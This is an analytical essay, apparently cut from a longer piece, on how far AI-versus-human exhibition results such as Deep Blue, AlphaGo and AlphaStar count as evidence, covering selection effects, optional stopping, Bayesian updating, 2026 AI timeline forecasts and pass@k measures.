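| AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa 10–0 | Right that it could beat professionals, but no proof that it was the best player | Easy to overstate: a later version ranked in the top 0.2%, not first | Uncertain: the wins came with one race and an unrestricted view of the map |
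| AlphaStar lost 0–1 to MaNa | Unclear from one game | Unknown | Uncertain: a later version reached Grandmaster level under stricter conditions than the 10–0 wins |
| o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 | Right | Overstated: the leaderboard predicts 84% of the points, not 100% | Good against the other models of August 2025, but newer ones led by February 2026 |

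## Which matches are held, reported and remembered

Deep Blue never had a longer public test like those of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, because IBM retired it after it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A match enters the record only if someone chooses to hold it and someone else chooses to write about it. A *selection effect* is a distortion that occurs because some results are more likely than others to be produced, published or remembered. It can arise when a developer decides whether to issue a challenge, whom to play and when, when the two sides agree which games count, when one side stops playing, and when people retell the result.

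### Ten teams and one headline

Imagine ten teams, each with a program exactly as strong as the human it plays. Each program plays five games. An equal player scores 4–1 or better with probability 6/32, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (26/32)¹⁰ ≈ 87%

Even a 5–0 sweep has a 27% chance of happening at least once among the ten teams, although its one-sided p-value for a single team is only 3.1%.

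How strongly a reported success counts as evidence depends on the *denominator*, the number of attempts behind the reported successes. A program that wins 75% of its games scores 4–1 or better in 63% of five-game matches. If only one team played, such a score is 3.4 times as likely from that program as from one equal to its opponent. If ten teams played and the public learns only that at least one of them did this well, the ratio falls to 1.14, because that outcome was almost certain with strong programs and 87% likely with equal ones.

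Publicity also inflates the apparent gap. Among equal players, five of every six scores in this range are 4–1 and the sixth is 5–0. If teams publicise only these scores, the average published score is

(5 × 80% + 100%)/6 = 83.3%

The winner then scores five points for every one the loser scores, which gives a lead of 400 × log10(5) ≈ 280 Elo points, although the true gap is zero. The table repeats the calculation for programs of other strengths.

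| True win rate | True gap | Chance of 4–1 or better | Average published score | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −191 | 1.6% | 81% | +255 |
| 50% | 0 | 19% | 83% | +280 |
| 60% | +70 | 34% | 85% | +296 |
| 75% | +191 | 63% | 88% | +338 |
| 90% | +382 | 92% | 93% | +446 |

From the first row to the fourth, the true gap rises by 382 points but the apparent gap rises by only 83, so the published scores mostly reflect the rule that decides which scores get published.

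Collecting more publicised matches makes the error look better supported. Six typical publicised matches between equally strong sides total 25–5, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.016%. But it takes 32 matches on average to produce six publicised ones, and the expected total over all 32 is 80–80.

The assumption that all the other matches go unreported is extreme. If half of the less impressive results were also published, the average published score would fall to 55% and the apparent gap to 37 points. A partial record of these results would therefore remove most of the distortion, provided that readers count them too.

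### Choosing the moment

Developers can test a program in private and wait until it seems ready. DeepMind had run such tests before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* quotes Chris Maddison, a contributor to AlphaGo, as saying internal tests "gave us confidence in our chances". Professionals who had studied the program's games from the previous October gave it a 5% to 10% chance of winning each game. At 10% a game, it would win a best-of-five match less than 1% of the time.

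The difference of opinion was public. On a Go forum that February, pookpooi (2016), in *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-*, shared a tweet from a scientific meeting. The tweet reported that professionals made Lee a 97% favourite and that Demis Hassabis had replied, "Our internal tests are telling us something different."

In those tests, the version of AlphaGo that went to Seoul won more than half of its games against the October version, even when it gave the older program a handicap of three to four stones. But a program's large lead over an earlier version of itself may shrink against people, as OpenAI Five's later did. Maddison said the team knew how strong AlphaGo had been in October but not how it now compared with a human of Lee's level.

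IBM also had results that Kasparov had not seen. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team said in a September 1997 lecture that a small version of the machine had beaten two commercial chess programs 10–0, according to notes an audience member posted online (brucemo (1997), in *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington*). In the same online discussion, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt quoted Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, as saying that this version used a single chip slowed to about a tenth of its normal speed. Hyatt added that Kasparov had predicted 8–2 for Deep Blue against such programs. The 10–0 result was a reason to think that Kasparov was underestimating Deep Blue, though it did not show that the full machine could beat a world champion.

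To see how this kind of screening affects the evidence, suppose half of all programs win 75% of their games against the champion and the other half win 25%. If developers issued challenges at random, programs would win half of their best-of-five matches, and a win would raise the probability that the program was one of the stronger ones from 50% to 90%. If developers tested in private first, so that nine out of ten challengers were strong, challengers would win 82% of their matches, and a win would raise that probability from 90% to 99%.

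An observer who knows about the private testing is less surprised by the public win, so it changes their mind less. The win is no less real, and the observer ends up more confident that the program is strong. The public games also provide new evidence, because choosing a program for its earlier results does not affect its luck in later games. By contrast, a developer who plays 20 games and publishes the best five is selecting games in which the program was lucky.

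Because of the screening, anyone who judged programs in general by the challengers would think they won 82% of matches against champions, when the true figure is 50%.

### Choosing the opponent

IBM chose the hardest human opponent available. Schaeffer and Plaat objected that the company had bought the right to play Kasparov instead of earning it through the qualifying matches that human challengers must win. Those matches would also have tested Deep Blue against several other styles of play. Still, playing the world champion is unlikely to overstate a program's strength as much as playing a convenient opponent would.

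A developer who knew which players suited its program could make the program look much stronger. The program that wins 70% of its games against leading players on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between opponents, would win about 85% against the most favourable of ten such players, since that player is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Its apparent lead would rise from 147 to 301 points without any luck in the games. Finding the right player would take private games or a close study of styles, so the risk is greater when a developer has tested against many people and announces a match with one of them.

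The opponent also has to care about the result. By 2012, Go programs were beating top professionals who gave them a handicap of several stones. Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, says it was unclear how seriously the professionals took these games.

### Ten games against Fan Hui

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, but that score covers only half of the games they played that week. Fan won two of the other five.

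In Diamond's insert, Toby Manning, the referee, describes the event as two separate five-game matches. In the mornings each player had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. In the afternoons they had only the 30-second periods. Silver (2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo in *Nature*, calls the morning games formal and the afternoon games informal. Fan chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

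| Games | AlphaGo's score | Estimated gap | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 5–0 | Infinite | −15 upwards |
| Informal | 3–2 | +70 | −305 to +500 |
| All ten | 8–2 | +241 | −40 to +635 |

The agreement matters because without it, somebody who wanted a 5–0 score could easily have decided afterwards that the fast games were only practice. Here the two sets of games were separated in advance, so 5–0 is a legitimate match result. It is still not the best estimate of the gap between the two players, because they also played five other games.

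The two scores do not differ enough to show that the time limits mattered. If Fan's two wins had been randomly distributed among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22% of the time. Fan told Manning after two days that he would probably do better with more time, although the only games he won that week were fast ones. The formal and informal games also affected each other. According to Manning, the opening of the fourth formal game had already appeared in one of the afternoon games, and the opening of the fifth had appeared in two.

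DeepMind used all ten games to compare Fan's rating with those of Go programs. The *Nature* paper lists every result, but it reports the 5–0 score in its main account of the match and the 3–2 score in the methods section. Most later accounts, including the University of Toronto's, give only the 5–0 score.

The match was also secret at the time. Manning had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what he was being asked to referee, and the result came out more than three months later. Nothing suggests that DeepMind would have concealed a defeat, but it could have improved the program and tried again without the public knowing. When matches are private, readers have to trust the developer about how many it played, because an independent referee can confirm only the games he saw.

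### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, publicly announced the first Deep Blue match about eight months ahead, with the city, number of games and type of time limit already settled. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game, lost the second and drew the next two. Kasparov, who had been studying its weaknesses as he played, won the last two games and the match 4–2.

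AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) recounts that IBM asked for another match. Its team built new chips, doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions a second and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full time. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu explains that Benjamin played the machine daily, taking back moves until he found a way to beat it. The team then fixed the weakness he had found.

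The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game. Deep Blue won the second with a strategic style he had not thought a computer capable of, and the next three were drawn. In the sixth game Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice in the opening and resigned after 19 moves. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes his later explanation that he had expected the machine to retreat, because computers did not give up a piece without seeing a concrete gain. Schaeffer and Plaat thought at the time that he had played two moves in the wrong order. According to brucemo's notes, IBM's team had included the sacrifice in the opening moves it prepared by hand, but had not expected to need it.

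The program also changed during the match. Campbell said the team altered it after the first game and installed the changes before the third. In later games they also raised the value it placed on king safety. The program that lost the first game may therefore have also won the second, but a slightly different version won the sixth. Hsu credits the high value on king safety with keeping Deep Blue on the attack after the sacrifice, and believes the 1996 version would have lost from that position.

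Kasparov's complaint was mainly about control. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the host, and it refused to give him games by the new machine beforehand or complete printouts of its calculations afterwards. He suggested that people might have helped Deep Blue in the second game. Schaeffer and Plaat call that accusation unsubstantiated and attribute the move that most impressed him to the extra time the machine spent on it. They agree that IBM paying all the officials could raise concerns, but note that Kasparov did not object to this in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that it was his own fault for accepting the conditions.

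Hsu defended IBM's secrecy in a 1998 talk. According to Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, Hsu asked whether Kasparov would be a "laughingstock" if he made the same request of a human challenger, and no challenger hands over his training games before a title match. Price found this the strangest argument in the talk, since IBM had used Kasparov's published games to prepare Deep Blue's openings. Hsu answered that Kasparov could study games by Deep Thought, the machine's predecessor. Price also reports that sharing games would have been difficult in practice, because few games by the full machine existed and most of the training consisted of Benjamin's take-backs, which would have shown Kasparov exactly how to win.

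Within weeks of losing, Kasparov demanded a third match. He wanted ten games over 20 days, an independent organiser and advance records of ten games that Deep Blue had played in front of his representative. The winner would take the whole prize. IBM declined, and in September 1997 a spokeswoman said that the company and its scientists wanted to move on to "other grand challenges", according to *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a page on the history of the world championship.

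Kasparov later turned down a match too. Hsu left IBM in 1999 and acquired the rights to the chess chip. According to *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999), a report from a talk that October, Hsu hoped to play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002 with a new chess card for an ordinary PC, and put his own chance of winning above 50%. Hsu then wrote to Kasparov's agent, and later described the exchange in an open letter, summarised in the Malaysian chess column *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000). The exchange ended with the agent writing that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way." This is only Hsu's account, and he admitted that he did not know Kasparov's reasons.

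### Stopping after a win

*Optional stopping* means deciding when to end a series based on the results so far. It can make an equal player look stronger even if every game is reported. In a series fixed at five games, an equal player finishes ahead half the time. If the player can stop as soon as they take the lead, they finish ahead 69% of the time. With up to 20 games, the figure is 82%.

The same applies to whole matches. If a side equal to its opponent asks for a rematch after a loss and retires after a win, it has a 75% chance of retiring as the winner within two matches, ignoring ties. IBM's decisions followed this pattern. That doesn't prove IBM stopped to protect the result, and its stated reason is plausible for a research laboratory that had reached its goal. But the pattern affects the evidence the same way whatever IBM's motive was.

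The table shows how the estimate depends on where the count begins. The ranges use the approximate formula for matches with draws, and the last row adds the two fast games that Deep Thought lost to Kasparov in 1989.

| Games counted | Machine's score | Estimated gap | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2–4 | −120 | −575 to +95 |
| 1997 | 3½–2½ | +58 | −140 to +310 |
| 1996 and 1997 | 5½–6½ | −29 | −195 to +125 |
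| 1989, 1996 and 1997 | 5½–8½ | −76 | −250 to +65 |

Kasparov won 6½–5½ over the 12 games of the two Deep Blue matches, but that total treats the 1996 and 1997 machines as one player. Deep Blue's score rose from 33% to 58% between the matches. That rise is only 1.2 standard errors and could be luck. But the new hardware, Benjamin's work, and Schaeffer and Plaat's judgement that the machine made fewer and smaller mistakes are good evidence that it had improved, so the 1997 games deserve more weight in judging the 1997 machine. Neither those games nor the combined total can show which side was stronger.

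Stopping early is much less harmful when readers have the whole record. Suppose a program loses one game, wins two and then retires. The probability of that sequence is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 if the program wins 75% of its games and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 if it is evenly matched with its opponent, so the likelihood ratio is 1.125. The decision to retire depended only on results that everyone can see, so it does not alter the ratio. Leaving out the first game doubles the ratio to 2.25. P-values, however, depend on what else could have happened, including when the series might have ended. Anyone calculating one for the 1997 match has to decide whether to treat the match as a fixed six-game contest or as the second attempt in a series with no agreed end.

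### Public defeats and what people remember

The ten-team calculation assumes that failures go unreported, which cannot happen when a match is announced months ahead and broadcast live. More than 60 million people in China watched AlphaGo's first game against Lee. Several machines have lost in public, among them Deep Blue in 1996, Claudico in 2015 and OpenAI Five at The International in 2018. Public failure was also normal in computer Go for decades. Diamond describes an annual contest in which the best program could win more than $1 million by beating trainee professionals without a handicap. The sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament with the main prize unclaimed.

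A public loss doesn't necessarily hurt a company, either. Schaeffer and Plaat quote IBM's estimate that the 1996 match brought it $250 million in free advertising, even though Deep Blue lost. The figure for the 1997 win was $500 million. A company may well want to play, therefore, before it is sure of winning. After a win, a rematch puts its status as the winner at risk, and Hsu thought the press would be less interested in one.

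Announcing a match in advance helps prevent the developer from hiding the result, but by then the developer has already chosen the program, the date and the opponent. It also doesn't affect which matches people remember. In the same month as AlphaGo's private win over Fan, the program Zen lost 3–1 in public to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a strong German amateur. Far fewer people have heard of that match. Anyone who relied on famous matches would conclude that Go programs in general had reached professional level in October 2015, but only one program is known to have done so by then, and the public did not learn of it until January 2016.

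Later accounts also exaggerate small margins. IBM's *Deep Blue*, an article on the company's history, records the 4–2 defeat but calls the 3½–2½ win a "resounding victory". If Kasparov had drawn the last game, the match would have been tied. The chess history page quotes the grandmaster Alex Yermolinsky's argument that Deep Blue became the 14th world champion by winning the match.

### Agreeing the rules beforehand

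Organisers can prevent much of this by *preregistering* a match, which means publishing its rules before the first game. The rules should fix the number of games, the time limits, which games count, how to score disconnections and whether either side may change its program. Parts of this are already common practice. Hsu's 1995 announcement settled the length of the first Deep Blue match, and the match in Seoul was fixed at five games. Fan and DeepMind agreed in advance which games would count, but the public learned those terms only along with the result.

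If a team wants to change its program during a match, it can publish the time of each change and keep the old versions. Readers could then see which version played which game. For Deep Blue, they have to rely on a listener's notes from a lecture given four months after the match.

Preregistration does not show how many attempts came before, so developers also need to publish the total, including private games against people, unfinished series and matches they called practice. Readers can then adjust the standard of proof. For ten teams that are no stronger than their opponents, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a one-sided p-value below about 0.5% for each team's result. Even a 5–0 score would not meet that threshold, but an 8–0 score, with a p-value of 0.4%, would.

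A rematch is informative even when nobody knows how many teams played a first match, because its games did not influence which program was chosen. A program no stronger than its opponent that became famous for a 4–1 win will score 50% on average in a second five-game match, and will win by 4–1 or better only 19% of the time. A program that wins 75% of its games will do so 63% of the time. A second such win therefore favors the stronger program by a likelihood ratio of 3.4, with no discount for how the first match was selected.

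A rematch can test whether the first result was luck only if the program stays the same. John Tromp, an amateur Go player, won a best-of-five challenge against Zen in 2010 and lost the rematch heavily in early 2012. Diamond describes steady improvement in Go programs over those years, so the second match is better evidence about Zen's progress than about whether Tromp's win was luck. The two sides should also agree to the rematch before the first match begins, when neither knows who will want to avoid it.

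Kasparov's terms in 1997 would have removed several of the problems he complained of, particularly IBM's role as organiser. But he also asked to play in the autumn, when he expected to be in his best form after a summer of rest and preparation. Ten games would still have measured the gap poorly. If the players were close in strength and drew half the games, the margin of error would have been about ±150 Elo points, compared with ±195 for six games.

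## How far one match should move a forecast

How far a match score should move a forecast depends on how much more likely that score is under some of the skill gaps the forecaster considered than under others. For AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, we can convert any Elo gap to a probability p of AlphaGo winning each game, then calculate the chance of that score as 5p⁴(1 − p). If AlphaGo was 400 points stronger, p was 10/11 and the chance of a 4–1 win was 31%. If the two were equal, the chance was 15.6%, so the score favours the 400-point lead by about 2 to 1.

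The last two columns show how strongly each score favours a given gap over equality. The final one is for a 5–0 sweep.

| AlphaGo's true gap | Chance of winning a game | Chance of 4–1 | 4–1, compared with equality | 5–0, compared with equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | 0.03% | 500 to 1 against | 5,000 to 1 against |
| −200 | 24% | 1.3% | 12 to 1 against | 39 to 1 against |
| 0 | 50% | 15.6% | – | – |
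| +200 | 76% | 40% | 2.6 to 1 for | 8 to 1 for |
| +400 | 91% | 31% | 2 to 1 for | 20 to 1 for |
| +800 | 99% | 4.8% | 3.3 to 1 against | 30 to 1 for |

The 4–1 score all but rules out a 400-point deficit, but it barely distinguishes a 200-point lead from a 400-point one. A sweep would have been ten times stronger evidence than the 4–1 score for a 400-point lead rather than equal strength, but it would have favoured an 800-point lead over a 400-point one by only 1.5 to 1. A short match like this can show that a program is not far behind its opponent, but it gives little evidence of how far ahead the program is.

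### A sceptic and a believer

Most people's beliefs cover a range of gaps, and a bell curve is a convenient way to describe them. Suppose a sceptic expected AlphaGo to be 400 points weaker than Lee, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and a believer expected it to be 200 points stronger, with the same standard deviation. Either can update on a grid:

1. List the possible gaps, for example every 100 points from −1200 to +1200.
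2. Write down the height of the bell curve at each gap.
3. Multiply each height by the chance of a 4–1 score at that gap.
4. Divide every product by their total, so that the results add up to one.

Before the match, the sceptic considered a gap of zero about one-seventh as plausible as a deficit of 400. The score is 500 times as likely with a gap of zero as with that deficit, so after the match a gap of zero is about 68 times as plausible.

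| | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Believer before | Believer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | −400 | −20 | +200 | +235 |
| 95% range | −790 to −10 | −275 to +225 | −190 to +590 | −25 to +525 |
| Chance that AlphaGo is stronger | 2% | 43% | 84% | 96% |

The same five games moved the sceptic's estimate by 380 points and the believer's by 35. The estimates began 600 points apart and ended about 255 apart. The sceptic had given AlphaGo a 1.3% chance of winning 4–1, and the believer 28%. An onlooker who trusted both equally before the match should therefore favour the believer's view by 21 to 1 after it.

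The sceptic's confidence matters as well as the starting point. With a standard deviation of 100 points instead of 200, the sceptic would end at about −235 and give AlphaGo less than a 1% chance of being the stronger player. Someone that confident could reasonably expect Lee to win a rematch after losing 4–1.

### What people expected in Seoul

Professionals gave AlphaGo a 5% to 10% chance in each game, which puts it 380 to 510 rating points behind Lee, close to the imaginary sceptic's starting point. *Part 4* (2016), a blog post that collected predictions, found almost no top player who believed AlphaGo would win. Ke Jie expected Lee to win in March, and Kang Dongyoon thought AlphaGo would take some games but lose the match. In polls on the eve of the first game, 75% to 85% of voters backed Lee.

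Lee had predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. The day before the match, he was less sure. He told a press conference that AlphaGo could imitate human intuition "a little bit" and that the match might not end with the score he had predicted, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016).

Most AI researchers had also expected to wait longer, close to a decade according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016). After the Fan Hui result, Jonathan Schaeffer thought a program might manage it within a year or two, but he would still have bet on Lee Sedol because AlphaGo lacked experience. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance after hearing more about the program. Both predictions appeared in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

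On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, some people gave AlphaGo better than a 60% chance of beating Lee, while one experienced forecaster gave it only 5%. The low forecaster reasoned that Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two against AlphaGo. Chess programs had also needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, and AlphaGo had five months. Another user asked why DeepMind would choose a date so soon and offer a $1 million prize if it expected to lose. The question was a good one because DeepMind had seen test results that the public had not. The low forecaster preferred not to infer much from the company's actions, but admitted that AlphaGo's current strength was unknown and that the forecast could be a serious mistake.

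The forecasts moved quickly once play began. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) closed just before the third game, with AlphaGo 2–0 ahead and the crowd giving it a 98% chance of winning the match. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 people put the chance that Lee would win at least one of those games at 25%. If AlphaGo had the same known chance in every game, that implies 91% per game, or a lead of about 400 Elo points. Two straight wins are only 3.3 times as likely with such a lead as they are between equal players, so the forecasters must have relied on other evidence too, such as their earlier beliefs and the quality of the moves. Lee then won the fourth game, but one such result does not prove that the 25% forecast was wrong.

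The result changed people's estimates so much partly because they had thought AlphaGo was much weaker than Lee, the one possibility that a 4–1 score rules out. They were also unsure how much it had improved since October. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean national team, said before the match that Lee would easily beat the October program but that nobody knew how much progress it had made. Someone with that doubt can change their estimate a lot without deciding that they had misjudged the earlier games.

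### A moving target

A match rates one version of a program on one date. According to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October 2015 version of AlphaGo would have lost to Lee, but said the March 2016 version was much stronger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives Elo ratings of 3,144 for the October version and 3,739 for the March version, a gain of 595 points in five months, or about 120 a month. The gap estimated from the Seoul match has a standard error of 194 points, equal to about seven weeks of improvement at that pace.

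If the professionals were right that the October program was 380 to 510 points behind Lee, adding 595 points puts the March program 85 to 215 points ahead of him, enough to win between 62% and 77% of their games. The professionals may therefore have judged the October program's level correctly and underestimated only how fast it was improving.

That calculation assumes DeepMind's ratings are accurate. Much of OpenAI Five's gain disappeared against people. If only half of the 595-point gain had carried over here, the March program would still have been 85 to 215 points behind Lee.

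The two human matches do not establish how fast AlphaGo improved. It scored 80% in both, if we count all ten games against Fan, so the natural estimate is that it improved by the difference in strength between Fan and Lee. But the standard errors of the two matches, 137 and 194 points, combine to about 237, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±465 points, almost as large as the whole improvement that DeepMind reported.

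Some amateurs did forecast from the rate of change. In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, the player Uberdude noted that AlphaGo had apparently risen from about 3 dan in February 2015 to 8 dan or more on the European scale in October. Uberdude expected diminishing returns but wondered how strong it would be after five more months. That was a better question than how Lee would do against the version that had beaten Fan.

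After the match, Lee said that humans still had "a good chance" against AlphaGo, according to DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016). But less than ten months later, a newer version called Master began a run of 60 wins. A chart published by Google DeepMind (2017) puts Master's rating at about 4,800, roughly 1,100 points above that of the program Lee had faced.

### Jump or trend

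Forecasters can extend a trend into the future, but they can infer much less from a sudden jump. In a longer argument about AI progress, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AlphaGo was such a jump. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects sudden leaps.

In a written discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano first measured progress in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and in 2012 the best ranked 4 to 5 dan on the amateur scale. The AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to more computing power during play, so by this measure it was roughly on trend.

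Yudkowsky thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. He suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the history look smooth, and he doubted the ranks claimed for the 2012 programs. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, which DeepMind put at 230.

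Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo. He took 200 points a year as the earlier rate of progress and put AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. The bottom row of the table shows his result, and the other two rows apply the same method to the earlier versions of AlphaGo.

| Version | Points above the 2012 programs | Years of progress at the old rate | Years that passed | Years ahead of trend |
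|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played Fan Hui, 2015 | 1,160 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Played Lee Sedol, 2016 | 1,750 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3,200 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and something for inflated ratings, but he thought his first estimate, that AlphaGo was five years ahead of trend, had been too low. His final guess was about ten years. The case for a jump therefore depends mostly on how quickly AlphaGo improved after October 2015. The score in Seoul adds little, because five games are consistent with both a program just ahead of Lee and one several years ahead of trend.

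The older data are poor. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* compares events played on two-core laptops with AlphaGo's October match, which used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. It also treats most national and online ranks as equivalent, though they differ considerably. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, as warning that ratings from before programs played online are unreliable because programs back then rarely entered human tournaments. These weaknesses affect the slope of the trend, and a steeper slope would make AlphaGo look less exceptional.

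MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* presents the other side's evidence. AlphaGo Zero was simpler than earlier versions and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. But the three days were only the training time, and DeepMind had spent years developing the method beforehand. A big improvement can also consist of many small ones. A reader of Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias pointed to the program that won a computer challenge at the board game Arimaa. It had gained about 400 Elo points in a year from a couple of changes worth 80 points each, a few worth 25 to 35 and many smaller ones.

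The deeper disagreement is about what Go has in common with other technologies. Christiano argued that a large team could make rapid progress at Go because so few people had worked on it, and that big jumps become rarer as more money and people enter a field. Yudkowsky thought advanced AI would behave more like a new invention than a mature industry. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten technological events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and 53 smaller or less certain cases. AlphaGo's ten-year jump would fall far short of the century threshold.

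### Forecasts in November 2026

Several forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, and none of them relied on an exhibition match. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes a change of mind over three months. Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

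Progress in mathematics was a major reason. AI models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and by autumn 2026 they had produced hundreds of important results and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This evidence is much broader than one match because it covers many problems and shows change over several years. The inference from mathematics to AI research is weaker. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI laboratories mainly need methods that work, so solving well-defined problems may be even more useful to them than to mathematicians.

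The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR judged that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

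Like the sceptic in Seoul, they had considered this outcome unlikely. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. If its chance under a rival model were 50%, observing it would favour the rival by more than 12 to 1. But they did not observe the speed-up directly. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much weaker evidence against the old model.

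Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations agree partly because they share inputs, such as the METR estimate and figures that AI companies report about themselves, so they are not independent confirmations. Patel also cites the METR assessment, so anyone who has already updated on either Patel's forecast or Lifland and colleagues' should give less weight to the other.

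However, Lifland and Kokotajlo's broader check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), had found progress running at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress. They later raised that figure to 75%. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings can be true because the first covers many measures of progress, while METR's covers a single rate at one company.

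Epoch AI's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, so luck on any single test has little effect. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous best. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equals about four months of progress. Like Kaggle's leaderboard, the index is better than a single contest for tracking how fast the best models improve.

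But it does not give a date for automated research, because nobody knows what score that would require. Lifland and colleagues tried to work one out by estimating how much each extra point on the index speeds up AI research. Changing only their assumption about the past moves the date from December 2027, if the companies' reports of earlier speed-ups are accurate, to July 2027, if all of the speed-up came in the past 12 months.

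Other well-informed people saw the same developments and changed their forecasts less. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. Erdil's odds are about 1 to 4, so he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 to reach even odds. The 4–1 score in Seoul provides a smaller ratio than that, whatever size of lead is compared with equal strength.

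## One-off AI demonstrations outside games

The mathematical results that changed Dwarkesh Patel's forecast came from OpenAI, which ran a model on open problems and announced which ones it had solved. AI companies have also reported that their models reached medal level in a student contest, settled an old puzzle and learned to attack software. These demonstrations resemble exhibition matches because a developer usually arranges them and the public sees only a few results. But outsiders can often check a proof or a working attack, and a correct proof remains correct even if the model found it by luck.

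### Possible and reliable

Just as one win showed that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, one correct proof shows that a model can prove a theorem, however many attempts failed first. A single proof doesn't show how often the model would succeed if it started again, or how it would do on other theorems. Estimating a success rate requires repeated attempts and a count of all of them, including the failures.

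Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of independent tries, and somebody lets it try five times. With p for the success rate and k for the number of tries,

success in at least one of k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

success in all k tries = p^k = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

Researchers often write these as pass@k and pass^k. A developer could truthfully report 83%, 30% or 0.2% for the same model on the same task. The table gives both measures for five tries.

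| Success rate per try | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

One success is enough for someone who wants a proof, but a model that makes payments has to get every one right. Even if it handles each payment correctly 90% of the time, it has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in five. The 83% chance of at least one success in five tries also helps only a user who can recognise the successful one, since an answer picked at random from the five has a 30% chance of being right.

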